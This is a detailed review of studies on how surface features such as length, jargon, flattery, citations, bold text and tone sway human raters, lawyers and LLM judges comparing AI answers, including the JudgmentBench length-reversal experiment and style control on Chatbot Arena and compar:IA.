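Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time. For example, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it longer, then rewrite the longer version to make it shorter again. Raters compared the two rewrites and never saw the original. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, any quirks of its rewriting should affect them about equally.

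For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the winner. Raters mostly preferred lists. The longer version won only 33.7% of the pairs that had a clear winner (30 of 89), and the version with more jargon won 20.9% (19 of 91). Flattering answers won about half the time.

These results seem to contradict the idea that raters reward length and impressive vocabulary, but the raters were not hurried. They had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work and paid $1 a pair, assuming each pair would take about four minutes. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which was likely to produce padding. Raters who dislike padding may still like a longer answer with more content. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

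A correlation between jargon and preference can be misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from an existing preference dataset. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may also have been more thorough, and raters may have tolerated the terms for that reason. The researchers suggest another explanation, that jargon is more noticeable when nothing else differs. The raters and requests also differed from those in the experiment, so the drop from 54.4% to 20.9% doesn't cleanly measure either effect.

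The result for flattery may understate its appeal, because receiving a compliment is more pleasant than watching a chatbot compliment a stranger. The requests expressed opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, but a model had written them and the raters had no stake in them.

### Added references

Citations are easier to test than tone, because a researcher can add them without changing a word of the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links that a search engine had found for the reply, and others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

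People trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, but they trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one. They trusted replies with random links less than those with relevant links but, according to the researchers, still more than those with none. Participants checked a citation, by moving the mouse over it to reveal its web address, in fewer than 10% of the replies that had one. They reported less trust when they checked, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The test comparing zero, one and five citations counts some 3,000 replies as independent when they came from about 300 people, so its result is less certain than it appears.

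Added references may influence readers less when they see both versions side by side. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three computer science graduate students to compare original answers with versions that were identical except for inserted citation markers. The average rating for factual consistency was 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the two versions were equivalent. Readers who see both versions can tell that the markers are the only difference, whereas Ding and colleagues showed each person one reply at a time. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups of readers were also very different.

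Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that researchers who could open the sources tended to favour answers with fewer but more varied citations. This is a correlation, not an experimental result, and real arena answers differ in much besides their citations.

### Is the content really the same?

All these experiments depend on the two versions having the same content, which rewriting can easily change. For example, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* by Miletić and Falk (2026), twenty language-technology researchers compared passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. They preferred the polished versions for clarity and excitement, with little or no difference in trustworthiness. But the instructions to GPT-3.5 came from prompts that colleagues and students use, and some asked it to improve coherence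 or readability. If it succeeded, the readers were right to prefer the result. GPT-3.5 also often removed references, a change of content that some readers might welcome and others would consider damage.

The same problem affects the other studies to different degrees. For each pair, Juzek and Ward chose two abstracts that the model had written separately from the same keywords, rather than adding words to a single abstract, so one may have explained the research better. They looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of other differences, but concede that there could be one. The jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues added probably made some answers harder to understand, which is a fault in an answer for the general public.

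Researchers can check for such changes by asking other people to look for them. Xu and colleagues, whose main subject was bias in LLM judges, had six graduate students compare 250 answers with wordier versions and another 250 with versions in a different tone. Three students rated each pair on facts, logic, completeness and overall quality. The averages ranged from 2.94 to 3.02, where 3 again meant equivalent. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, the researchers also tested whether any average difference was smaller than 0.3 points, a limit they had set in advance, and found that it was on all four measures.

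This check is worth copying, but it has limits. The average can be near 3 even if the rewrite made some texts worse, and 6.3% of the ratings marked the wordier version as worse overall. A difference of less than 0.3 points might also be enough to shift a close vote by two or three percentage points, the size of the effect that Juzek and Ward reported. Style can also sway the people doing the checking. If a confident tone makes a rater miss a factual error, someone checking that the facts are unchanged can miss it too, unless they look the facts up.

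None of these experiments isolates vivid imagery, so they can't show whether hurried raters reward the "eyeball kicks" that critics complain about in model-written fiction. The flattery test comes closest to testing warmth, but a reply can be warm without flattering anyone.

Imagery would be especially hard to vary without changing anything else. Suppose the plain version of the bear story says that the bear swam home, and the ornate version that he carried the moon home on his back. The ornate version also moves the scene to night and makes the bear seem lonelier. Researchers could ask separate readers to list the events in each version and discard any pair whose lists don't match. This would keep the plot the same but not the mood, which many readers would consider part of a story's content.

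The experiment would also need many raters if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% to 40% preference at the usual significance level, researchers need about 200 independent votes. For a preference of 52.4% to 47.6%, they need about 3,400.

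## How rater time and the form of the question affect judgements

Raters can reach different verdicts on the same two texts depending on the task they are given. A lawyer might say which of two memos is better, or score each memo against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a set number of points. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers at Stanford University and two companies, Snorkel AI and Harvey, asked lawyers to do both and timed them. They then ran a follow-up to test how much the lawyers' choices depended on the length of the texts.

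### Rubrics and pairwise choices

The 30 tasks resembled work at large US law firms, such as outlining objections to a subpoena or rewriting a clause in a client's favour. The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years' experience, with a median of 10.

To compare the two methods, the researchers needed documents whose order of quality was set in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels. For the top level, they told it to make six qualities "excellent": analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. For the other two, they asked for "good" or "intermediate" on all six. They wanted the gaps to be fairly subtle. As a check, they used GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge, and it picked the excellent document over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good over the intermediate in 67 of 100.

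For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level. The lawyer either scored all three or chose the better document in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from one task to the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
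| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the first row, a rubric judgement is a comparison of two scores given by the same lawyer, with equal scores counting as half a match. The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' verdicts on a task before checking the order, so it can be high even when individual lawyers often disagree with the intended order. Each pair of quality levels on each task received about 17 votes. If 17 people vote independently and each has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time.

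Even after averaging all the lawyers' rubric scores, the higher-quality level scored higher in only 57% of comparisons. This is probably because documents from two different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. For example, if a criterion gives points for mentioning a deadline, a memo that only mentions it earns the same points as one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. The researchers acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better.

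The difference in time is also hard to interpret. Both methods required a lawyer to read three documents for three judgements, but in the pairwise version the first choice required two new documents and the last required none. A lawyer could spend ten minutes reading before the first choice and one minute on each of the others, so the low median neither proves nor rules out that the lawyers skimmed. The researchers suggest that some of the time saved may have come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

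### What happened when the longer text changed sides

In 99.3% of the pairs, the longer document was the one meant to be better, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always chose the longer document would have been much more accurate than the lawyers.

The lawyers weren't choosing the longer document every time, or they would have scored far above 66.9%. But the overlap with length means that every result in the table is also a result about length. Pairwise choices favoured the longer document about 67% of the time, compared with about 54% for rubric scores. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or they may have made the lawyers less susceptible to the influence of length. It isn't possible to tell which from the original data.

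So the researchers reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with this target:

new length = 2 × (length of excellent document) − (length of original weaker document)

If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the weaker one would be 3,000, making it longer by the same 1,000 words. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. The table shows how often they chose the excellent document.

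| Excellent document compared with | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the weaker document was longer, it won a small majority. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model. L is the number of percentage points that an excellent document gains from being longer, and Q is the number it gains from everything else:

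before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other isolates L, and adding them isolates Q:

L = (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 − 50 = 7.0

The excellent documents originally won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 points above an even split. Length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The model implies that the excellent document would have won 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

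The calculation assumes that an excellent document loses as much from being shorter as it gained from being longer. In the example above, however, the excellent document starts out twice as long as its rival, while the new rival is only one and a half times as long as the excellent document. If readers notice proportions rather than word counts, the reversal gives the weaker document a smaller advantage than the excellent one had, and the model underestimates the effect of length. But the original data gave little sign that the size of the gap mattered. The lawyers matched the intended order in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest.

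The model also assumes that only length changed, which is harder to believe. A language model with another 2,000 words to fill may cover points that the short version skipped. The before-and-after figures would be the same if length was worth only 5 points and the excellent document's other advantages fell from 15.3 points to −1.3 because the rewritten document had become just as good. Length would then account for only a quarter of the original preference. If the extra words were mostly padding that annoyed the lawyers, the true effect of length would instead be larger than 13.3 points.

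For these reasons, the 66% isn't a measure of bias. Completeness matters in legal work, and a lawyer who prefers a document because it covers more exceptions is judging it properly. People mostly rejected padding in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. That makes it more plausible that the longer legal documents contained something extra the lawyers wanted, although the readers and texts were very different. To test this, other lawyers could list the correct and relevant points in each document. If the longer rewrites were preferred even when they made no more of those points, the case for bias would be much stronger.

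The most senior lawyers seem to have cared less about length. Those with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of their pairwise choices, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The intended order was almost exactly the order of length, so experience may make lawyers harder to impress with a long document, or senior lawyers may simply like short ones. The most senior group had only seven people.

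### Does comparing texts exaggerate style?

Raters who see two texts side by side can easily spot the differences between them, including differences that don't matter. A rater who scores one text at a time may never notice that one sounds slightly more confident than another. If so, pairwise comparison could increase surface-feature bias.

Some LLM judges are more easily swayed by surface features when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers for which a judge had already picked a winner. They rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then ran the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped 9%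 of the time. The four judges were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind current models.

Part of the advantage of scoring may come from its coarseness. In a separate test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. When asked which answer followed the instructions better, the judges declared a tie in just 2% to 7% of comparisons, but when scoring the answers, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Identical scores were correct here. But a scale that hides differences in style by producing mostly ties can also hide real differences in quality, as the legal rubrics seem to have done.

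Human preferences can differ depending on whether people score answers or compare them in pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and separately compared the same answers in pairs. Preferences derived from the scores conflicted with the pairwise choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. These conflicts included cases in which one method produced a tie and the other a winner, not only those in which they picked opposite winners. If the three outcomes (a win for either answer or a tie) were equally common, two unrelated sets of judgements would conflict 67% of the time. People also gave many answers the top score of 7, so tied scores were probably common. The conflicts were concentrated in pairs that people saw as close.

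In individual cases, Bansal and colleagues noticed that people gave higher scores to answers packed with information but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing two. The LLM judges would lead us to expect the reverse. One possible explanation is that a second answer gives the reader something to check the first against. If one answer dates an event to 1912 and the other to 1915, a careful reader knows that at least one is wrong, whereas someone who sees only the first may accept it. In this study, people did not favour longer answers either when scoring or when comparing.

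Whether people score answers or compare them in pairs can also change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of several Alpaca answers. When people compared answers in pairs, the system trained on choices led plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on scores led by 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer could therefore favour one training method over the other only because of how the question was asked.

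People tend to agree more when they compare than when they score. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge images, measured agreement on which of two images was better. Kappa was 0.373 when people compared the images directly and 0.306 when their preferences were inferred from scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that eight people judging how well captions fit images were faster and more consistent when they compared. Any two of them made the same choice 95% of the time. But most of the pairs contained one good match and one poor one, about two points or more apart on a five-point scale, so the right choice was usually obvious, whereas choosing between two competent short stories would be much harder.

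### What response times show

Time data can help spot some shortcuts, because a rater who decides in ten seconds can't have read two long texts. A decision that takes two minutes is harder to interpret.

In *JudgmentBench*, pairwise choices in the slower half of the data matched the intended order 70.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% in the faster half. This doesn't necessarily mean that slower lawyers judged better, because matching the intended order nearly always meant choosing the longer document, so the slower judgements also favoured length more. The lawyers also set their own pace. Those who took longer may have been more conscientious or working on different tasks, or they may have left the page open while doing something else. These figures can't show that extra time weakens a preference for length, and if anything they suggest the opposite.

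A fast choice can also be a sign of confidence. Studies of decision-making often find that people choose more quickly when they have a strong preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to use this to train better reward models. Suppose a rater picks story A over story B in 20 seconds and story C over story D in 90. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats the two choices alike. ResponseRank also encourages the model to put a wider gap between the scores of A and B than between those of C and D. If f is the gap for the fast choice and s the gap for the slow one, training tries to make this number as large as possible:

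[eᶠ ÷ (eᶠ + eˢ + 1)] × [eˢ ÷ (eˢ + 1)]

The first bracket rewards a wider gap for the faster choice, and the second is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that C beats D. With f = 1.7 and s = 0.5, the result is 0.42. Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.17, so training moves the model towards giving the faster choice the wider gap.

The method worked well with simulated response times. A model trained this way needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match ordinary training. The method didn't work with real response times when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a collection of choices by 227 crowdworkers in which four people judged each pair of texts. They compared times only within the same worker, because some people are always quick, and grouped the comparisons by length, but the times still didn't usefully indicate how strongly people preferred one answer.

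Besides choosing an answer, the crowdworkers had to rate several qualities and write a justification, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the time these extra tasks took masked the time spent deciding. Agreement among the four workers was a better guide to the strength of a preference. Using it improved the reward model's score on a standard test, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own statements that one answer was slightly or clearly better improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

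Even if faster choices reliably indicate stronger preferences, giving them more weight could make surface-feature bias worse. It would give extra weight to the choice of a rater who glances at two stories and immediately picks the one with the prettier opening. Comparing each rater's times only with their own doesn't solve this, because the same person may read carefully in the morning and skim after lunch.

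### The cost of a closer look

A project that wants raters to read closely can give them a task that requires it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four people compare long answers based on documents such as news articles and Wikipedia pages. Before choosing, the raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds a pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice.

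Highlighting added only 9% to the time partly because these raters already spent nearly seven minutes on each pair and read carefully without it. It would add far more than 9% for a rater who normally decides in 30 seconds, and such raters need the extra step most. A project that pays by the pair would have to raise its rates or expect careless highlighting.

Raters highlighted an average of 4.7 passages they disliked per answer and 0.5 they liked. When several people judged the same answers, they agreed moderately on which was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement over passages as a failure, since nobody had to mark every good or bad passage.

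Highlights could help researchers study bias, although this study wasn't about style bias and doesn't show whether highlighting changed anyone's choice. If all of a rater's highlights fall in the opening paragraphs, the rater probably stopped reading there. If raters who prefer an ornate story highlight its imagery as what they liked, that is better evidence of taste than a vote alone. If they praise its plot instead, a researcher can check whether the plot deserves it.

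### Asking the same person again

A preference should be reasonably stable if it reflects someone's taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They could say one answer was slightly or much better, or that the two were about the same.

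The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called one slightly better.

To see what 68% means, suppose that a rater has a favourite in every pair but picks it only some of the time, with probability p. If the two votes are independent and there are no ties, the chance of choosing the same side twice is:

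p² + (1 − p)²

If people picked their real favourite 80% of the time, p would be 0.8 and this would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the overall result. The same calculation implies that they picked it about 85% of the time for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones, so a single slight preference is only weak evidence of someone's real favourite.

There are too few votes to be confident about the difference between strong and slight preferences. The 95% interval for slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%, even ignoring that all the votes came from only ten people. People probably are more consistent about strong preferences, but a 15-point gap could easily come from chance.

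This kind of inconsistency doesn't create a style bias by itself. If raters switch their choices at random, the switches push every result towards an even split, and more votes will compensate. But surface features are most likely to decide the choice when two answers seem close, and forced-choice designs include many such choices. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, for instance, were told to choose even when it felt "like a coin toss".

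*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deals with the problem by testing its model only on the 291 pairs in which people had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but also easier, and it leaves out the cases in which style probably matters most. To find out whether style sways close decisions, a developer would have to keep the pairs with slight preferences and collect several votes on each.

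Judgements of similarity may be steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in the opposite order. No rating moved by more than one point. But similarity is a different question from preference, and the standard for consistency was more lenient. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" on the preference scale is also one point, but it would count as a change of side in the 68% figure.

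### Do written reasons show careful reading?

Some projects ask raters to justify their choices, partly to discourage careless voting. These justifications may be weaker evidence of why raters chose as they did than they appear. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two short chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading calling it their choice. Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%).

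Many participants went on to defend the reply they had not chosen. One had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's name, the "morning star", with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This is a text version of choice blindness, an effect psychologists first demonstrated with photographs of faces. The result doesn't mean that 91% of choices were thoughtless. Some people may have noticed the swap and assumed the website had made a mistake, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. The answers were also only 50 to 500 characters long, and people could no longer see both versions. A swap between two 600-word stories with different plots would be much easier to notice.

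If people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, a convincing reason is weak evidence of why they made a choice they did make. A rater who picked the ornate bear story for its first line could sincerely write that it had better character development. Wu found that explanations of swapped answers were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write, so a project manager couldn't have identified them by length or writing time.

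Asking for reasons might also help because people who know they will have to explain a choice may read more carefully before making it. But Bharadwaj and colleagues required reasons from everyone, and Wu gave everyone the same mixture of explained and unexplained choices, so neither study can show whether the requirement changed anyone's vote.

### Has anyone tested whether more time helps?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether more reading time reduces style bias in judgements of AI writing. A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned raters different amounts of time to compare the same texts, although one may exist. Termignon and colleagues warn that some visitors to the French arena compar:IA may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead, but they don't measure this.

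The closest studies don't properly test how reading time affects judgements of style. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose how long to spend, so their speed may reflect differences between the lawyers themselves. The three-day retest had people judge again, but it didn't give them more time or vary the style. A proper test would randomly assign reading times to people judging plain and ornate versions of the same text.

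A maximum time would be easier to enforce than a minimum, because a website can hide both stories after 30 seconds but can't make anyone read for five minutes. People in the unhurried group might leave the page open and look at their phones, which would make extra time seem less useful than it is. Researchers could find out who had read to the end by asking questions about the plot after the vote. They shouldn't simply discard people who fail, though, because the people left in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

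The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 600 independent votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 54% in an ornate story's share of the votes. They would need about 6,800 in each group if the bias were as small as the one Juzek and Ward found for overused words (52.4%) and extra time removed it completely.

The effect of extra time may also differ between surface features. A few more minutes might help raters notice padding, which becomes tedious as they read on, but do little to help them catch a factual error stated confidently.

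## What the votes in public arenas reward

Public arenas collect far more judgements than any experiment, mostly from people who typed the request themselves. But the two answers in a vote usually differ in content as well as style, so counting how often the longer one wins doesn't show why it wins. Arena operators try to separate the effects of style and content with style control, which adds measured style differences to the Bradley–Terry model. The adjusted ratings estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

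### How style control works

In the basic Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that model A beats model B (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the difference between their strengths, a − b. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. Each g is a style coefficient, which gives the effect of that difference on the odds. The coefficients and the strengths are estimated together from the votes.

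LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena at the time, released its first style-controlled rankings in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length:

z = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

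For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but few readers would notice the first, while in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other. The researchers also rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary from vote to vote.

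Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.2. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival then multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the two models were otherwise evenly matched, the longer answer would win 55% of votes instead of 50%, a difference of about 35 points on a leaderboard. A model whose answers are usually that much longer than its rivals' would lose roughly 35 points under style control.

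The calculation can separate the effect of length from that of strength only because lengths vary. If A wins 60% of votes when its answer is longer than B's and 50% when it is shorter, the formula attributes part of A's success to length. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, votes between these two models couldn't separate the two effects, and the estimate would have to come from other pairs. Even when lengths vary, if A writes its longest answers on subjects where its knowledge is strongest, the formula attributes the effect of that knowledge to length.

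### What Arena found in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 analysis, length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had a much smaller effect. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These models are now obsolete, but the pattern lasted at least another year. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

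In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did better than negative ones, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and want it to comply.

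These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. A model that writes enthusiastically may also be a capable one, and some "negative" answers may have been curt refusals that people disliked for other reasons. Arena's full regression accounted for model, length and formatting. It lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the arena, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a version without the formatting features, positive tone was still strongly associated with winning.

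In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist Caoui (2025) found a similar pattern in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui controlled for each model's scores on standard benchmarks and still found that voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones. They strongly disliked tentative answers. That is reasonable when the question has a settled answer, such as the boiling point of water, but it also penalises answers that are uncertain for good reason.

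### How Arena's main ranking treats style now

Arena's main text ranking appears to use style control by default, although the evidence is indirect. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the ranking of models that search the web would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, without style control, because style affected those votes differently. This exception would make little sense unless style control was the default elsewhere. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the company has logged every change of method since July 2025, and no changelog entry up to late October 2026 reverses that default. Arena also still publishes a text ranking without style control. The default adjustment may not cover tone, since the data LMArena released in 2025 listed only length and formatting counts for style control.

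Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons. In these votes, the left-hand answer had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

Correcting for position is uncontroversial, because an answer doesn't improve by appearing on the left. Correcting for whether the previous winning answer came from the same company's model is harder to justify. LMArena found in 2025 that Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, but that the two versions it examined closely held up better when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Voters may have got used to the Gemini style, or a model may write a better reply when it continues from text like its own. Adjusting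 for length also raises the question of whether the correction removes a bias or a real difference in quality, and it does so for a much larger share of votes.

### What 137,293 French votes show

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed votes on the French arena compar:IA in much more detail. They used 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner to rate 116 models. They measured each answer as it stood when the visitor voted, which mattered in the 11% of conversations that continued afterwards.

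They measured language as well as length and formatting. Their main measure of vocabulary variety is the number of different words in a 50-word stretch divided by 50, averaged over stretches along the whole answer. A stretch with 40 different words scores 0.8. A single ratio for the whole text would make long answers look repetitive, because any writer reuses more words as a text goes on.

The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a given formatting feature than its rival. All figures control for which models wrote the two answers.

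| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Apart from a small rise for code blocks in the last column, the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to appear together. An answer with headings usually has bold text and lists too, so the figure for one feature considered alone includes part of the effect of the others. The last column uses only 127,092 votes because some answers lacked a language measure. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because bold text scored +20.4% in those same votes before the researchers added length and language.

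In the full analysis, vocabulary variety was more strongly associated with winning (+16.8%) than any formatting feature was. The figure for length was +8.3%, and the readability formulas added little.

If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an 11% increase in odds means the one with more bold text would win only about 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. Even odds are 1 to 1, so the increase makes them 1.11 to 1, and 1.11 ÷ 2.11 is 52.6%. For vocabulary variety, the share is 53.9%.

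Small advantages like these can still rearrange a leaderboard, because a model's tendencies affect all its votes. A 52.6% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 18 points. Hays and colleagues found only about 56 points between first and twentieth place on Arena, so 18 points would span about six places if the models were evenly spaced. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all their features, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

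Style control, which is on by default, also moved some models a long way on the public compar:IA leaderboard on 27 July 2026. It took GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that only shows that it fits their expectations. Some surprising results remained, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, ranking well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

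Bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning before accounting for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. More than half of the initial association therefore came from differences between models. The models that win most tend to use more bold, and they may win for other reasons.

### What voters might be responding to

Answers with more varied vocabulary tend to win more votes, which is hard to explain if voters mostly glance at them. Voters can see bold text without reading, but they have to read at least part of an answer to notice its vocabulary. A couple of opening sentences might be enough, though, so the result doesn't show that voters read to the end. It also doesn't show that they like fancy words, because specific detail makes vocabulary more varied too. Names don't seem to explain the whole association, which persisted, at +13.3%, when the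 researchers left out capitalised words as a rough way of excluding them. In fiction, the measure can't distinguish ornate imagery from precise description.

Length mattered far more when answers were short. In votes between shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% in votes between longer ones. One possible explanation is that short answers often leave something out, while long ones have already covered the main points. Another is that voters judge by apparent length, since the difference between one paragraph and three is easier to see than the difference between nine and eleven.

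The researchers found a positive association with bold text in all 14 subjects they examined, from politics to cooking. They also sorted requests by task, using keyword rules that left about a third unclassified. In the 12,587 writing requests, bold raised the odds by 15.1% after adjusting for other formatting but not length. For translations the estimate was −11.8%, although chance could explain it. Bold has no obvious use in a translation, so voters might reasonably see it as a fault.

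Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% (a 53.7% win rate) in votes cast after a single request, but by only 3.1% (a 50.8% win rate) in votes cast after two or more. Headings followed a similar pattern. The association with vocabulary variety hardly changed, from +16.2% to +13.7%.

Better evidence may explain why visitors favour bold text less after several requests. Someone who has asked three follow-up questions knows whether a model understood them and corrected its mistakes. But visitors choose whether to continue, and only 11% sent more than one request before they voted. Those who did may have had harder problems, cared more about the answer or received two poor first replies. The number of requests also doesn't measure attention, since someone can read a single answer carefully or skim five. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the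 difference as a reason to run an experiment. If their explanation is right, randomly adding bold to otherwise identical answers should change votes more after one request than after several.

Even if such an experiment confirmed the pattern, bold text might be helping voters rather than misleading them. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, which found that headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they read. Learning from a textbook is different from choosing between two chatbots, but bold text is still useful to a voter if it helps them find the main point faster.

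### Other arenas and other voters

Length makes a much bigger difference in the raw votes of Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%; the rest were losses or ties. A 2,000-token gap is nearly three times the length of the typical French answer. The figures also don't account for which models write the longest answers. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, dropped from first to fourth.

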